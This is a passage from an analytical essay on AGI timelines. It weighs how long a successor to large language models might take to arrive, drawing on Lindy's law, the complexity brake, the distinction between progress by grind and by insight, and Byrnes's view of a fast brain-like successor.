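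The formula measures age in years, but new approaches come from research, and much more research is done now. Suppose the effort going into AI has doubled every three years since 2017 and keeps doing so. If we measure the transformer's age by the total effort since 2017, the even chance arrives when that total has doubled, which takes less than three years instead of nine. Alexander thinks that in most fields the growth in researchers roughly cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so he expects faster progress than Lindy's law predicts and treats the law's figure as an upper bound on the wait.

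AGI might also need more than one advance as big as the transformer. If it needed two, and the wait for the second began when the first arrived and had the same odds, the chance of having both within three years would be about 4 per cent instead of 25, and within nine years about 18 per cent instead of 50. Alexander's argument covers one missing advance, so sceptics who think several are missing have little reason to accept his dates.

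### Reasons to expect a successor, and reasons to doubt it

The human brain is the best evidence that a stalled approach could have a successor. It is a physical system that does everything AGI is supposed to do, so at least one workable design exists. This is a strong argument against predicting that AGI will never be built, but a very weak one against predicting that it won't be built by 2040. People had long known from watching birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

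Alexander's other reason is that money and computing power go to whatever works. He argues that the leading laboratories have no reason to risk much on anything else while LLMs keep improving. If the improvement stopped, they would try the alternatives they already knew about, and after a few months of confusion progress would resume where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went on building bigger models, and a new approach could start with the data centres that exist now.

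This assumes that one of the known alternatives works. Several rival designs for language models, such as Mamba and RWKV, do about as well as transformers but don't clearly beat them. If they are all hitting the same limit, replacing the transformer won't remove it. But these designs learn from the same text in much the same way, so a shared limit might come from that text and not affect a system that learned differently.

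A loss of funding can stall every approach at once. After ALPAC's report on machine translation and Lighthill's on AI, governments cut support for much more than the methods that had disappointed. The stall of one approach can therefore delay its successor. LLMs have received far more investment than any earlier approach, and investors who lost that money might be slow to fund the next idea. Success can also hold back other approaches. Chollet said in 2024 that excitement about LLMs had drawn attention away from other research and set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. If he is right, a stall in LLMs would free some talented people to work on other approaches.

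Ideas may also be getting harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip makers kept up the pace by hiring more researchers. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet reports roughly linear progress in every field he knows, however many people join it. This supports Alexander's view that growth and difficulty usually cancel out, but the pace would slow if the hiring stopped.

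### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves openly defended the second premise. Their 2011 essay in *Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", answered Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, and creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought each was unlikely to work by 2045.

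Their main reason was the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Evolution and experience have shaped each structure in the brain separately, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer, so every closer look shows more variation. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling thinks the same is true of macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another said Newton had only revealed how much more there was to explain.

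The complexity brake slows the understanding of cognition, and it slows the building of AI only if builders need that understanding. Allen and Greaves thought they did, writing that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). Within days, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanners let people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's argument against this, recounted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together.

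Progress came by the third way, without anyone having to understand or copy a brain. Engineers trained networks on text, and the networks learned to write and solve mathematical problems in ways the engineers still mostly can't explain. Allen and Greaves's claim about understanding has therefore done badly, at least for these abilities. Their forecast for 2045 is still open. AI Impacts had noted that the essay didn't measure how fast AI research was moving or how far it had to go, so nobody could tell whether slow progress would be too slow.

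In a reply excerpted in the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read his book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer critics who said the brain was too complicated. But Kurzweil also relied on steady exponential trends, and Allen and Greaves made the good point that conceptual breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule.

### Grind and insight

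Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between progress by grind and progress by insight. Their ultimate example of grind is Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Many engineers in many fields work on chips, and their separate successes and failures average out to a smooth curve. Progress that depends on one missing idea lacks this averaging.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing models that extrapolate from history by imagining that events had gone a little differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. They apply this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which uses the dates of past revolutions such as farming and industry to predict the next. The pattern fails because the industrial revolution could easily have started earlier or later. Moore's law passes because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it.

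The intervals between approaches to AI look much more like Hanson's revolutions. Werbos's 1974 thesis attracted little notice, and if Rosenblatt had read something like it in 1965, there might have been no wait after perceptrons. Because one widely read thesis could have changed the pattern, it is a poor basis for predicting the next interval, whether by Lindy's law or by drawing a line through the dates.

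Some waits are more predictable than others. When perceptrons stalled, the field lacked a method for training hidden units, and finding one took an insight. By the time expert systems stalled, that method was already in print, and researchers mostly lacked fast enough chips and large enough collections of data. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a contest to classify ImageNet's photographs with a many-layered network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Someone in 1990 who knew how much computing such a network needed could have used Moore's law to estimate the year roughly.

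Alexander's expectation of a few months of confusion would be reasonable for the second kind of wait, because the laboratories now have the chips. More chips help much less when the idea is missing, since they let researchers try more ideas but somebody still has to think of the right one. A sceptic who accepts that LLMs will stall usually can't tell which kind of wait would follow.

### Byrnes on a sudden successor

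Byrnes doesn't expect more training or added tools to get LLMs to AGI, but he does expect a successor, which he thinks will probably work like the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to run roughly the same learning method throughout, and nobody knows what that method is. He argues that it can't be enormously complicated, because about 25,000 genes have to hold the instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body. He guesses that somebody will find the method in 5 to 25 years, but he stresses that this is very uncertain.

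Byrnes expects progress to be very fast after that. LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitating human text, which in his view brought them close to human knowledge quickly but makes it hard to go much further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned go by playing against itself. He thinks reaching the level of a skilled human is the hard part for such a system, and passing it takes little more than extra training. He estimates that going from a system hardly anybody thinks relevant to AGI to one far beyond human ability would take at most two years and no more than about 30 person-years of research.

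If Byrnes is right, a stall of LLMs would be almost useless as evidence about the field. The field could look stalled for ten years and then leap ahead, because the important work would be happening in toy models that few people were watching. Alexander instead expects a successor to pick up where LLMs stop and continue at the same rate, so the trend in LLMs would still help predict future progress.

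An obvious objection is that such a powerful method would be worth so much that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for long, but he points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis has also resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize.

The limit that Byrnes sees for LLMs looks less certain than it did in 2025. Reasoning models don't learn only by imitation, and one of them solved the problem that Knuth had been stuck on for weeks. Byrnes also thinks that training a human-level system could take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte each, they would fill about 3,000 of the largest such cards, so his estimate assumes that an efficient program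 would need only a tiny fraction of that storage. No system of the kind he describes has yet done anything impressive, so his view of how fast one would improve depends on his reading of neuroscience and on the comparison with AlphaZero.
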